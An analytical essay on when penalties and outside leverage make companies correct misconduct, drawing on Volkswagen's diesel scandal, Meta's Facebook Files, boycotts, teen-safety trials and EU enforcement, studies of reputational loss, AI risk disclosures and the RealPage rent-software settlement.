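Continuing is more profitable than stopping when the future gain plus the avoided cost of the fix exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a further sanction multiplied by its size. Over the next three years, the company would gain $30 million from the tips by continuing and avoid spending $5 million on a new payment system, for a total of $35 million. If it expects a 50% chance of losing another $60 million, its expected loss is $30 million, so it gains by continuing. At 60%, the expected loss is $36 million, and it should stop.

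This second calculation doesn't include the original $100 million, so a penalty can exceed everything the conduct earned and still leave the company with no reason to stop. A company that has paid no penalty may still stop if it is nearly certain that a regulator would punish it for continuing.

Past penalties do have indirect effects. They show that the regulator is willing to act, which raises q, and courts often punish repeat offenders more heavily, which raises S. Past penalties can also deter other companies that are still deciding whether to start, much as OSHA's press releases improved safety at neighbouring workplaces.

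When a fault is very expensive to fix, a company has a reason to hide it as well as to keep it. Volkswagen's managers faced this second decision in 2014, after the road tests, and chose to conceal the software. Confessing would have brought fines and an enormous repair bill. Concealment probably looked cheaper for as long as the managers thought regulators could not prove anything.

Both formulas assume the company knows the odds and cares only about averages. Real companies have to guess p and q, and one that could go bankrupt may avoid a gamble that looks profitable on average.

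### Volkswagen and Facebook

By May 2024 the diesel scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €32 billion in fines, refits and legal costs, according to Claims Journal (2024). In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had breached an earlier privacy order by deceiving users about their control over their personal data. Facebook did not admit the allegations.

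| | Volkswagen | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Admitted | Settled without admission |
| Cost | Over €32 billion | $5 billion |
| Annual revenue | €213.3 billion (2015) | $55.8 billion (2018) |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 15% | 9% |
| Annual operating profit | €12.8 billion before special items (2015) | $24.9 billion (2018) |
| Operating profit needed to cover the cost | 2.5 years | 2.4 months |
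| Share price | Fell by about a third in two trading days | Rose 1.8% on the day the press reported the settlement |

The two costs look fairly similar as shares of revenue, but Facebook kept far more of its revenue as profit. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much a fine hurts a company, although many laws use it to set the maximum fine.

Volkswagen set aside $7.3 billion within days of its diesel scandal and had booked $35 billion in charges by October 2020 (Fortune, 2020). Volkswagen (2016) reported an operating loss of €4.1 billion for 2015, after a diesel charge of €16.2 billion. Yet revenue rose by 5.4% that year, and unit sales slipped only from 10.2 million vehicles to 10.0 million (Volkswagen annual report, *Brands and Business Fields*). The scandal broke in late September, so these figures capture only its first few months.

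Facebook had warned investors in April 2019 to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the market had had months to adjust. The rise in Facebook's share price in July suggests that the settlement was no worse than investors had feared, but it doesn't measure how much the whole affair cost the company.

Neither company has published what the conduct earned, but a rough comparison is possible for Volkswagen. The scandal cost the company about €2,900 for each of the 11 million cars involved. In 2015 its operating profit before special items was about €1,300 per vehicle sold. Cheating would have had to earn more than twice that amount per car to be worthwhile, which seems very unlikely. Volkswagen scores a 2 for penalty on the 0–2 scale.

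The average cost per car differed greatly between countries. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that Volkswagen paid mainly in the United States, which had fewer than 600,000 of the cars. If exactly half the money had gone there, the cost would have been about €27,000 per American car and €1,500 per car elsewhere. The true gap is presumably wider. It is much less clear that the cheating lost Volkswagen money outside the United States.

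Facebook scores a 1, because nobody can compare its penalty with its gain. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, argued that a proper estimate of the gain would probably be well above the $5 billion penalty. If he was right, Facebook made money on the alleged violations even though the penalty was then the largest ever imposed for violating consumers' privacy.

### The managers' own calculation

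Companies pay the fines for decisions their managers make, and a manager's gains and losses can be very different from the company's. A manager may get a bonus or a promotion for a product that succeeds by cheating, and may have left by the time anyone discovers the cheating.

Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, agreed in 2021 to pay the company €11.2 million over his role in the diesel scandal, which had cost it more than €30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* reports that Rupert Stadler, who had run Audi, was to pay €4.1 million for about €300 million of damage attributed to him. Both may end up paying more. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2025 that the shareholders' approval of the deal might be void because the company had not let them ask about the two men's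 assets, and the approval of Stadler's settlement has since been overturned.

A prison sentence is harder to pass on to shareholders than a fine. The German broadcaster DW reports that a court sentenced a former head of diesel engine development to four and a half years and a former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. A manager who expected such sentences might refuse to cheat even if the company stood to gain. But the highest-ranking defendant, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's development board, received the lightest sentence of the three, a suspended term of one year and three months.

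### How economists measure reputational loss

A company's total loss can include reputational loss, the fall in its value beyond what it has to pay. To estimate this, economists work out how the company's shares would normally have moved, given what the whole market did, and attribute the rest of the movement to news of the misconduct. If a share falls 3% on a day when it would normally have fallen 1%, the news has cost the company 2% of its value. If fines and damages come to 0.5% of its value, the remaining 1.5% is the reputational loss.

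| Misconduct | Cases | Main victims | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US financial misstatement, 1978–2002 | 585 companies | Investors | Over 7.5 times all legal penalties |
| UK financial rules, 2001–2011 | 26 | Customers or investors | 2.31% of company value, about 7.5 times fines and compensation |
| UK financial rules, 2001–2011 | 14 | Third parties | None detected |
| US environmental violations, 1980–2000 | 478 | Mostly outsiders | Not distinguishable from zero |

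The largest of these losses come from financial fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied companies that the SEC had pursued for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company. For each dollar of inflated market value, a company lost that dollar when the misstatement was revealed, plus another $3.08. Of the extra loss, $0.36 reflected legal penalties and $2.71 reflected lost reputation, meaning lower expected sales and higher costs of borrowing and doing business.

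By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) found that polluters' shares fell by about as much as the legal penalties would cost. The following details come from a summary of the study by Mirova, an asset manager. The first press report of an allegation cut a company's value by an average of 1.69% over two days. Companies with larger eventual fines lost more, but the type of harm and the cost of the clean-up made no difference. Excluding cases that first reached the press at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, too little to distinguish from chance.

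That sample ended in 2000, before social media and before many investors screened companies for their environmental records. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and still found no significant reputational loss on average. Fines had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

Both American studies have trouble with timing, because news of a case can leak out over years. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids this problem by using British cases. Until about 2011, British financial regulators usually kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the payment together. The researchers started with 341 announcements and were left with 40 after removing those about individuals or unlisted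 companies, and those where news had leaked or something else might have moved the share price.

In the 26 cases that harmed customers or investors, such as the mis-selling of mortgage products, shares fell by 2.62% over three days, while fines and compensation came to 0.31% of company value. In the other 14, which included failures to guard against money laundering, shares rose by 0.24%, a rise that could easily be due to chance. Fines were slightly larger in this group, so smaller fines can't explain the difference in share prices' reactions.

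Armour and colleagues report that reputational losses were about nine times the size of fines alone. Across all 40 cases, the average reputational loss was 1.41% of company value, or about five times fines and compensation together. Even with compensation included, The Times was probably wrong in 2009 to call the threat of these fines a "footling expense", at least for companies that had harmed their own customers.

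A company's value could also fall by more than the fine because the company will no longer profit from the misconduct. Armour and colleagues checked whether shares fell further when the misconduct had clearly been profitable, and found no sign that they did.

Because none of these studies measured what the misconduct earned, they can show that a fraud cost a company several times its fine, but not that the company should have expected to lose money on it. They also include only companies that regulators or reporters caught, so they give no estimate of p, the probability of being caught.

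### AI harms in securities filings

Nobody has run a comparable study of fines and reputational loss for a large set of AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger and colleagues (November 2026), offers indirect evidence. US-listed companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so if a kind of AI harm threatens a company's profits, it should appear in the company's filings.

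The researchers sorted 1,901 incidents and the AI risks named in company filings into the same 24 types. An incident counted as covered if the company disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed the type of risk in the chatbot incident in its filings, but not the type in the search incident.

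Overall, filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. The gap also appears within individual companies, so it isn't only because some companies disclose more than others. Before the incidents occurred, Alphabet had disclosed the risk types of 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

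Only 1% of incidents led a company to revise what it told investors in a way that referred to the specific product, technology or harm involved. Most companies kept the old wording or changed it in general terms. Either choice can be costly, because describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened may mislead investors. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the SEC $100 million over such statements about the misuse of user data, separately from its $5 billion privacy settlement.

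The filings fit the idea that harm to outsiders costs companies little, but they don't prove it, because Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures, not costs or share prices. For a company as large as Alphabet, even an expensive incident may be too small to matter to investors. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

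### Whether investors overlook harm to outsiders

It is tempting to conclude that investors punish harm to customers and ignore harm to everyone else. The evidence supports a narrower claim.

Investors mark down a polluter's shares by roughly the legal costs they expect, and they seem to take off little more for damage to its reputation. A company that poisons a river may lose few customers, because the people downstream don't buy its products. If no regulator or court makes it pay, investors have little reason to mark down its shares.

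In exceptional cases, harming outsiders is very expensive for a company. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* examines 55 pollution lawsuits against industry leaders whose shares fell by at least 5% more than expected. The researchers chose these cases partly because the falls were large, so the cases don't show the average fall, and part of each fall may reflect expected legal costs.

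Investors in the British cases may have reacted to how serious the misconduct seemed rather than to who suffered from it. Half of the 14 third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly, which investors may have regarded as paperwork. When Armour and colleagues controlled for company size, industry, the size of the payment and the 2007 financial crisis, the gap between the two groups fell from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5. The gap remained statistically significant, but 40 cases is a small sample for that many controls.

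Volkswagen harmed both its customers, who had paid for cleaner cars than they got, and other people, who breathed the exhaust. In the first two days of trading after the scandal broke in September 2015, the company's value fell by roughly €25 billion, less than the scandal eventually cost it. If harm to customers reliably caused a large reputational loss, the fall should have been much larger than that cost. The comparison is rough because investors could not have known how large the bill would be, but it gives no sign of a large reputational loss on top.

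Facebook allegedly deceived its users, but advertisers provide nearly all its revenue. Users affect that revenue only if enough of them leave or share less, and investors evidently didn't expect that.

So whether the victims can make the company worse off probably matters more than whether they are customers. Lenders who have been deceived can charge more for the next loan. A driver who has already bought a diesel car can refuse to buy another, but that choice may not come up for ten years.

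Which harms cost companies money can also change. Allmendinger and colleagues found that before 2024, filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 15% of incidents in which AI discriminated against groups or produced toxic content about them. Since then, the figure has been 97%. Disclosure of many AI risks rose after ChatGPT's release, and new laws took effect in the same period, so it is hard to tell what made companies take these harms more seriously.

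When a firm harms people it doesn't do business with, most of its loss has to come from legal penalties. A research summary from Seattle University sets out the principle that the expected total penalty should equal the conduct's total cost to society, so legal penalties must be larger where reputational loss is small. Armour and colleagues accordingly argued in a VoxEU column that fines should be much larger when the victims are third parties.

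Maximum fines limit how far regulators can follow this advice. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a very large online platform up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Act allows up to 7%, or €35 million if that is higher, for prohibited practices. Suppose a platform breaks the rules and this adds 1% to its revenue every year at no extra cost. After ten years it has gained 10% of a year's revenue, and a single maximum fine under the Digital Services Act would take back only 6%. The platform would still have profited, even if it had known from the start that it would be caught after ten years.

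## Whether anyone can withhold what the company needs

Caps on fines matter less if someone has leverage over the company, meaning the power to withdraw the custom, advertising, labour, capital or permission to operate that it depends on. The California Air Resources Board had leverage over Volkswagen because the company could not sell its 2016 diesel models in the United States without certificates.

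In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A company takes complaints more seriously when it believes the people complaining might leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first and take their criticism with them. A company with little competition may be glad when these critics leave.

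Critics of Facebook's content moderation have been able to publicize their complaints through leaked documents, congressional hearings and years of press coverage, but very few of them could hurt the company much by leaving.

### Three disclosures from the Facebook Files

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before she left Facebook. The company, which also owns Instagram, renamed itself Meta that October.

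Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said the platform let ordinary users speak on equal footing with elites. The documents described a programme called cross-check, which covered at least 5.8 million prominent accounts in 2020. It exempted some of them from enforcement entirely and gave others an extra review before moderators enforced the rules. An internal review in 2019 had concluded, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

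Facebook replied that cross-check existed to prevent mistakes with posts that needed more context. It accepted some of the criticism as fair and said it was already fixing the programme. In December 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but does not control, concluded that cross-check served business interests more than Meta's stated human rights commitments. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations in whole or in part, but it kept the programme and refused to label the protected accounts publicly. The case therefore scores 1 for correction on the 0–2 scale. The board is neither a court nor a regulator, so the claim that Facebook misled users about cross-check remains an allegation.

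The research on teenagers is weaker evidence of deception. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health. According to a company slide from the year before, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook objected that the Journal had picked out the worst result. Facebook's researchers had asked about 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety. On 11 of them, more of the girls with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

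Both the slide and Zuckerberg's statement could be true. The girls were also reporting their beliefs about Instagram, which cannot establish how it affected them. But Congress and parents had heard about the benefits and not the slide. Within two weeks of the first article, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact teenagers and what they see.

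The third disclosure concerned how Facebook ranked posts. In January 2018 the company said it would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, a change Zuckerberg presented as good for users' well-being. According to documents reported by the Journal and the Washington Post, the software gave a post one point for a like and five for an emoji reaction, even if the emoji was an angry face. Facebook's own data scientists found that posts that drew many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or abuse.

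Facebook lowered the value of an angry reaction in stages and cut it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and violent material, and they used the site as much as before. A company spokesman denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, which he said were much older.

This is the clearest correction of the three, and Facebook made it a year before the leak, so publicity about the documents can't have caused it. Removing the points for anger also did not reduce user activity. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg had resisted a broader change to the ranking if it would noticeably reduce interactions between users. Facebook's staff could apparently get a problem fixed by complaining, as long as the fix didn't reduce activity much.

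Haugen's complaint reached regulators and legislatures on two continents, but customers stayed, and Facebook's revenue in the last quarter of 2021 was 20% higher than a year earlier.

### When Apple threatened to remove the apps

The leak also describes a case in which Facebook responded much faster. In 2019 the BBC found people using Instagram and other apps to buy and sell domestic workers in the Gulf states. Apple threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from its App Store, which would have stopped iPhone owners from downloading them. Facebook quickly took down more than 1,000 accounts. It acknowledged in an internal document that it had known about the problem before the BBC and Apple raised it.

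Facebook therefore had the proof, the rule and the means to act for some time, but it acted on a large scale only when a company that controlled its access to customers threatened it. Even then, it did not fix the problem completely. Two years later, the Associated Press could still find such accounts with a simple search in Arabic.

### A month without a thousand advertisers

Advertisers provide nearly all of Meta's revenue, so in principle they have more leverage than anyone. In June 2020 a group of civil rights organisations, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July to protest hate speech on the site. More than 1,000 companies joined, among them Unilever and Verizon. Facebook's shares fell by about 8% on 26 June, the day Unilever announced its decision.

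Zuckerberg told employees that he expected the advertisers to return "soon enough". Facebook's revenue for July to September was $21.5 billion, 22% more than in the same months of 2019. It might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to stand out while the pandemic was pushing businesses to sell online.

The arithmetic was against the organisers from the start:

1. Facebook's 100 largest advertisers provided 16% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2020.
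2. If all 100 had left for one month of the next quarter, Facebook would have lost a third of that, or about 5% of the quarter's revenue.
3. Many of the 100 did not join, so the money at stake was smaller.
4. Facebook sells advertising space by auction. When a large bidder leaves, the price falls and other advertisers buy the space, which replaces part of the lost money.

Facebook had about nine million advertisers at the time, most of them small. A shop that gets most of its orders through Facebook would risk going out of business by leaving, and Facebook would lose almost no revenue.

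The boycott did win some concessions. Facebook agreed to an outside audit of its controls on harmful content near advertisements. It also began labelling posts that broke its rules but stayed up as newsworthy. In October it banned Holocaust denial, which the organisers had demanded, though Facebook attributed the ban to rising antisemitism and widespread ignorance of the Holocaust.

An owner who is willing to lose money can withstand even a very large withdrawal of advertising. Twitter relied more heavily on large brands than Facebook did, and many of them left after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, far more than Facebook ever lost. He still did not restore the old moderation rules, and in 2024 the company, by then called X, sued an advertisers' association and several of its members.

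Boycotts have also become legally riskier to organise. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission allowed two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge only if they agreed not to steer clients' money away from publishers because of their political views. An individual advertiser can still leave a publisher for any reason.

### Users, employees and shareholders

A user who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends who stay, but does little harm to a platform with billions of users. In a 2023 experiment by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, US college students wanted $47, on average, to give up Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Yet they would have paid $10 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, give it up.

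Many of these students would have preferred to leave as a group, but no single student could arrange that, so continued use is poor evidence that users are satisfied. Hirschman's threat of exit hardly works here, because leaving hurts each person more than it hurts the company.

Employees are harder to replace than users. In June 2020 several hundred Facebook employees stopped work for a day because the company had left up a post by President Donald Trump that they read as a threat to shoot looters. Mark Zuckerberg met them and kept the post up. A one-day protest is a complaint rather than a resignation, and too few employees resigned to slow the company down.

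At most large companies, investors who dislike a scandal can try to replace the chief executive, but Meta's shareholders can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, whose special shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority. They can only push down the share price by selling.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. UN investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. Local groups had been warning the company for years. Reuters reported that in early 2015 Facebook had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese.

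The Rohingya had almost nothing to withhold from Facebook. They were worth little to advertisers, and Myanmar denied most of them citizenship, so no government was pressing their case with the company. Facebook removed the army chief's account in August 2018, hired about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers and admitted in November that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the site to incite violence. By then UN investigators, reporters and US senators had taken up the matter. Refugees later asked Facebook to pay for a $1 million education project in their camp. Amnesty International reported that Facebook declined, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

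### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users write corrections instead. It also loosened its rules on what people could say about immigration and gender. Its automated systems would look mainly for serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and Meta would wait for a user to complain before acting on lesser ones.

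Meta said it had been removing too much content, and estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would catch less of the harmful material, but argued that the tradeoff was worth making.

This may well reflect a real change of judgment. Stricter moderation removes more harmful posts but also more harmless ones, and reasonable people set the balance differently. In an earlier case, Facebook banned claims in February 2021 that people had made the COVID-19 virus, then lifted the ban three months later as scientists and officials took the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. A loosened rule isn't necessarily a relapse, because the stricter rule may have been wrong.

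Meta's later figures fit the trade-off Zuckerberg described. The company reported that moderation mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share of Facebook views that went to violent or graphic material rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either figure.

The timing points to political pressure as well. Meta announced the changes two weeks before Trump returned to office. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison during the campaign. When a reporter asked Trump whether the changes were a response to those threats, he answered, "Probably." Later that month Meta paid $25 million to settle a lawsuit in which Trump had challenged the suspension of his accounts. The two explanations are compatible, since Zuckerberg may have wanted looser rules for years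 and found that the election made them safer to adopt.

Advertisers hardly reacted. Meta's revenue rose from about $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports the 2025 figure.

### The free-speech objection

If governments have the leverage that users and advertisers lack, they can use it to suppress lawful speech. Zuckerberg complained in 2024 that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Facebook to remove posts about COVID-19, including jokes, and said he regretted not objecting more strongly. Critics of the January 2025 changes suspect that the next administration pressed for less moderation. A company that moderates to please whoever is in power is not correcting its misconduct, even if one side likes the result.

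US courts have limited such pressure but have not settled where it becomes unlawful. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs could not show that those contacts had harmed them. In another case that year, the justices wrote that a state may not impose its own idea of balance by interfering with a platform's choice of posts.

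Section 230, a federal law, also protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. To get around it, people who sue over harm to children have targeted design features such as endless scrolling. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns readers against celebrating its defeats in court. The worry is that a feed holds people's attention because of what is in it, so liability for the feed can become liability for speech.

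That objection is much stronger against an order to remove depressing posts, which would make a judge decide what teenagers may read, than against an order to silence notifications at night, which applies regardless of their content.

### What the American trials obtained in 2026

Between March and August 2026, three cases on harm to young users reached very different legal results.

| Case | Legal status | Money | Changes to the apps |
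|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta | Jury and judge found against Meta, which said it would appeal | $375 million, then $567 million | Time limit, warnings and chatbot restrictions, in New Mexico only |
| A young woman v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found both negligent; Meta has appealed | $6 million | None; the case was for damages |
| State attorneys general v. Meta, federal court in Oakland | Consent judgment without admission | $12.2 billion to $17.2 billion over ten years | Time limit, night block and hidden like counts, in the United States |

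The New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Unless an appeal overturns it, the verdict is a finding that Meta misled the public, which the Facebook Files alone could not provide. In August the judge added the second sum and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he set no deadline. He also did not restrict endless scrolling or autoplay, reasoning that rivals use them too and that restricting only Meta would harm it.

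The Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman who started using their apps as a child. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as quoted in ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The award was trivial for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits were pending.

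The attorneys general sued in 2023, after an investigation that followed the Journal's reports (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Their trial opened on 18 August 2026, with Zuckerberg due to testify. Eight days later the judge entered a settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). MLex (2026) notes that the main settlement far exceeds the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay over privacy in 2019.

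PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) goes through the terms in detail:

- Teenagers get two hours a day across Meta's apps, not counting messages or videos of at least 22 minutes, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. A parent can relax the daily limit.
- Like counts disappear by default, and teenagers can choose a feed in date order without personal recommendations.
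- Meta must meet targets for recognising teenagers who pose as adults. Within a year, its own tools may misclassify no more than 14% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 7% of those aged 13 to 15.
- If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app and the night block starts at 10 p.m.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta may not make further false or misleading statements about its safety features. If Meta's software contradicts what the company tells parents in the future, Meta could therefore be in breach of a court order. In 2021, such a contradiction was mainly an embarrassment.

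The guaranteed $12.2 billion is about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, but the company has ten years to pay it. The sum includes $459 million for unrelated complaints about user data. The money alone would probably not have changed how Instagram works. The states had leverage because they could take the company to trial and obtain orders it could not escape by paying.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He wanted the agreement to address the recommendations themselves, since two hours of harmful material is still harmful. His complaint is fair, but if Meta does not define harmful content, the states might have to, which raises the free-speech objection.

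Competition also complicates the remedy. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, and calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. Meta has an obvious interest in seeing its rivals restricted. But if it is right about teenagers, their exit would punish the company that corrected its product and reward rivals that did not. The settlement reflects this concern by making about $5 billion of the total payable only if rivals accept similar limits and the most profitable of them also pay the states.

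Most of the product changes are not due until early 2027, so for now the settlement scores a 1 for correction. The settlement also leaves individuals and school districts free to sue. In October, the company settled with another young plaintiff during a trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

The consent judgment came almost five years after the Facebook Files. The leak gave investigators a reason to look and some idea of what to look for. The pressure came from officials who could act for millions of people without any user deleting an app.

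### Enforcement under the Digital Services Act

European regulators are in a weaker position than California's car inspectors were. A social network needs no certificate to operate, so it keeps running while the European Commission builds a case. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can seek a temporary suspension of a service through national courts only as a last resort, when the breach involves a serious crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

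The Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta in April 2024. By early December 2026 it had made these findings about Facebook and Instagram, among others:

| Subject | Preliminary finding | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reporting illegal posts and appealing against removals | October 2025 | Binding commitments |
| Keeping children under 13 off the apps | April 2026 | Preliminary |
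| Addictive design | July 2026 | Preliminary |
| Scam advertisements | December 2026 | Preliminary |

Meta can answer the preliminary findings before the Commission decides, but some headlines treat them as final. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* describes the finding as preliminary in its summary, while MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported that the apps "violate" the Digital Services Act through endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The New Mexico judge left these features alone because rivals used them. The Commission can avoid that problem because the act lets it bring the same case against every large platform.

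The scam case shows how advertisers' money can discourage a company from correcting misconduct. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says that millions of scam advertisements were shown to users in the EU billions of times, and that Meta's assessment of the risk remained largely unchanged through four annual reports. In November 2025 Reuters published internal documents in which Meta estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and too inclusive, and said that it fights fraud aggressively. Whatever the true share, fraudsters pay Meta for these advertisements, and the users they defraud have little leverage over the company.

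If the Commission confirms a breach, it could fine the company up to about $12 billion, based on 2025 revenue, which is close to the guaranteed part of the American settlement. The threat of a fine also faces resistance from outside Europe. When Zuckerberg announced the January 2025 changes, he said he would work with Trump to push back against governments that wanted more censorship, citing Europe's laws as an example. The Commission denies that the act makes platforms remove lawful posts.

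The case about reporting tools ended without a contested ruling when the European Commission made Meta's promises on reporting and appeals legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 30 November 2026). Meta has four months to carry them out.

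## Whether the fix removes the fault and can be checked

After a company agrees to change its software, as Meta has in the United States and Europe, someone still has to check whether the change removes the fault. For example, after customers use one-kilogram weights to show that the grocer's scale adds 50 grams to every bag, the grocer might respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What the grocer does | What a customer finds |
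|---|---|---|
| Fix to the fault | Recalibrates the scale | Every weight and every bag reads correctly |
| Fix to the visible sign | Sets the scale to read correctly at exactly one kilogram | The old test passes, but other bags still read 50 grams too heavy |
| Promise | Announces that the scale will be accurate from next month | Nothing has changed yet |

Volkswagen's 2014 recall treated only the symptom, because emissions fell somewhat but the cars kept the software that recognised the test. Everyone could still agree on what a real repair would be. With RealPage's rent software, the two sides disagree about what the fault was, and therefore about whether the settlement removed it.

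### How the software used landlords' private data

RealPage's main pricing products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, recommend rents for apartments in large buildings. The US Department of Justice describes a process that worked roughly like this before the company changed it:

1. RealPage collected private data from the software that landlords use to run their buildings, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy.
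2. It trained models on the pooled data to predict how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment and how likely a current tenant was to renew.
3. To price a particular building, the software also used competitors' private data to work out a floor and a ceiling for the rent.
4. It recommended a rent, which the landlord could accept or override. Landlords could also set the software to accept recommendations automatically.

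Signed leases are valuable because they show what tenants actually pay, while an advertised rent may leave out a discount.

In October 2022 ProPublica reported that ten companies managed 70% of the apartments in one Seattle neighbourhood, and that all ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings. Former employees said landlords adopted as many as 90% of the software's recommendations. A RealPage executive, asked at an industry event what part the software had played in recent rent increases of up to 14.5%, had answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." RealPage confirmed to ProPublica that it fed clients' private rents into the software, but said it aggregated the data and complied with the law.

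The main developer of Lease Rent Options, a rival to RealPage's software, told ProPublica that he had built it on public market data to prevent concerns about collusion. RealPage bought the product in 2017. But according to the Justice Department, its users type in market data themselves, and some have entered competitors' private figures. A company can therefore remove a data feed from its software and still leave landlords able to enter the same data by hand.

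The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants the following January. They alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data and align their prices by using the same software, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software. They also alleged that the software favoured rent increases, because it would recommend rents above the ceiling but not below the floor. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

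### What the consent judgment changed

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement in May 2026, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. The discrepancy matters little in practice because RealPage had agreed to follow the terms until the court decided.

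| Subject | What RealPage must do | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Stop using competitors' private data | Public data, the landlord's own data and a few exceptions |
| Training its models | Use other landlords' private data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from a current lease | Older private data, with actual rents going into only one of the three models |
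| Limits on price changes | Make them symmetrical and let each landlord set them | Increases and decreases within the landlord's limits |
| Accepting recommendations | Stop rewarding landlords for accepting and let them override freely | Automatic acceptance within limits that each landlord sets |
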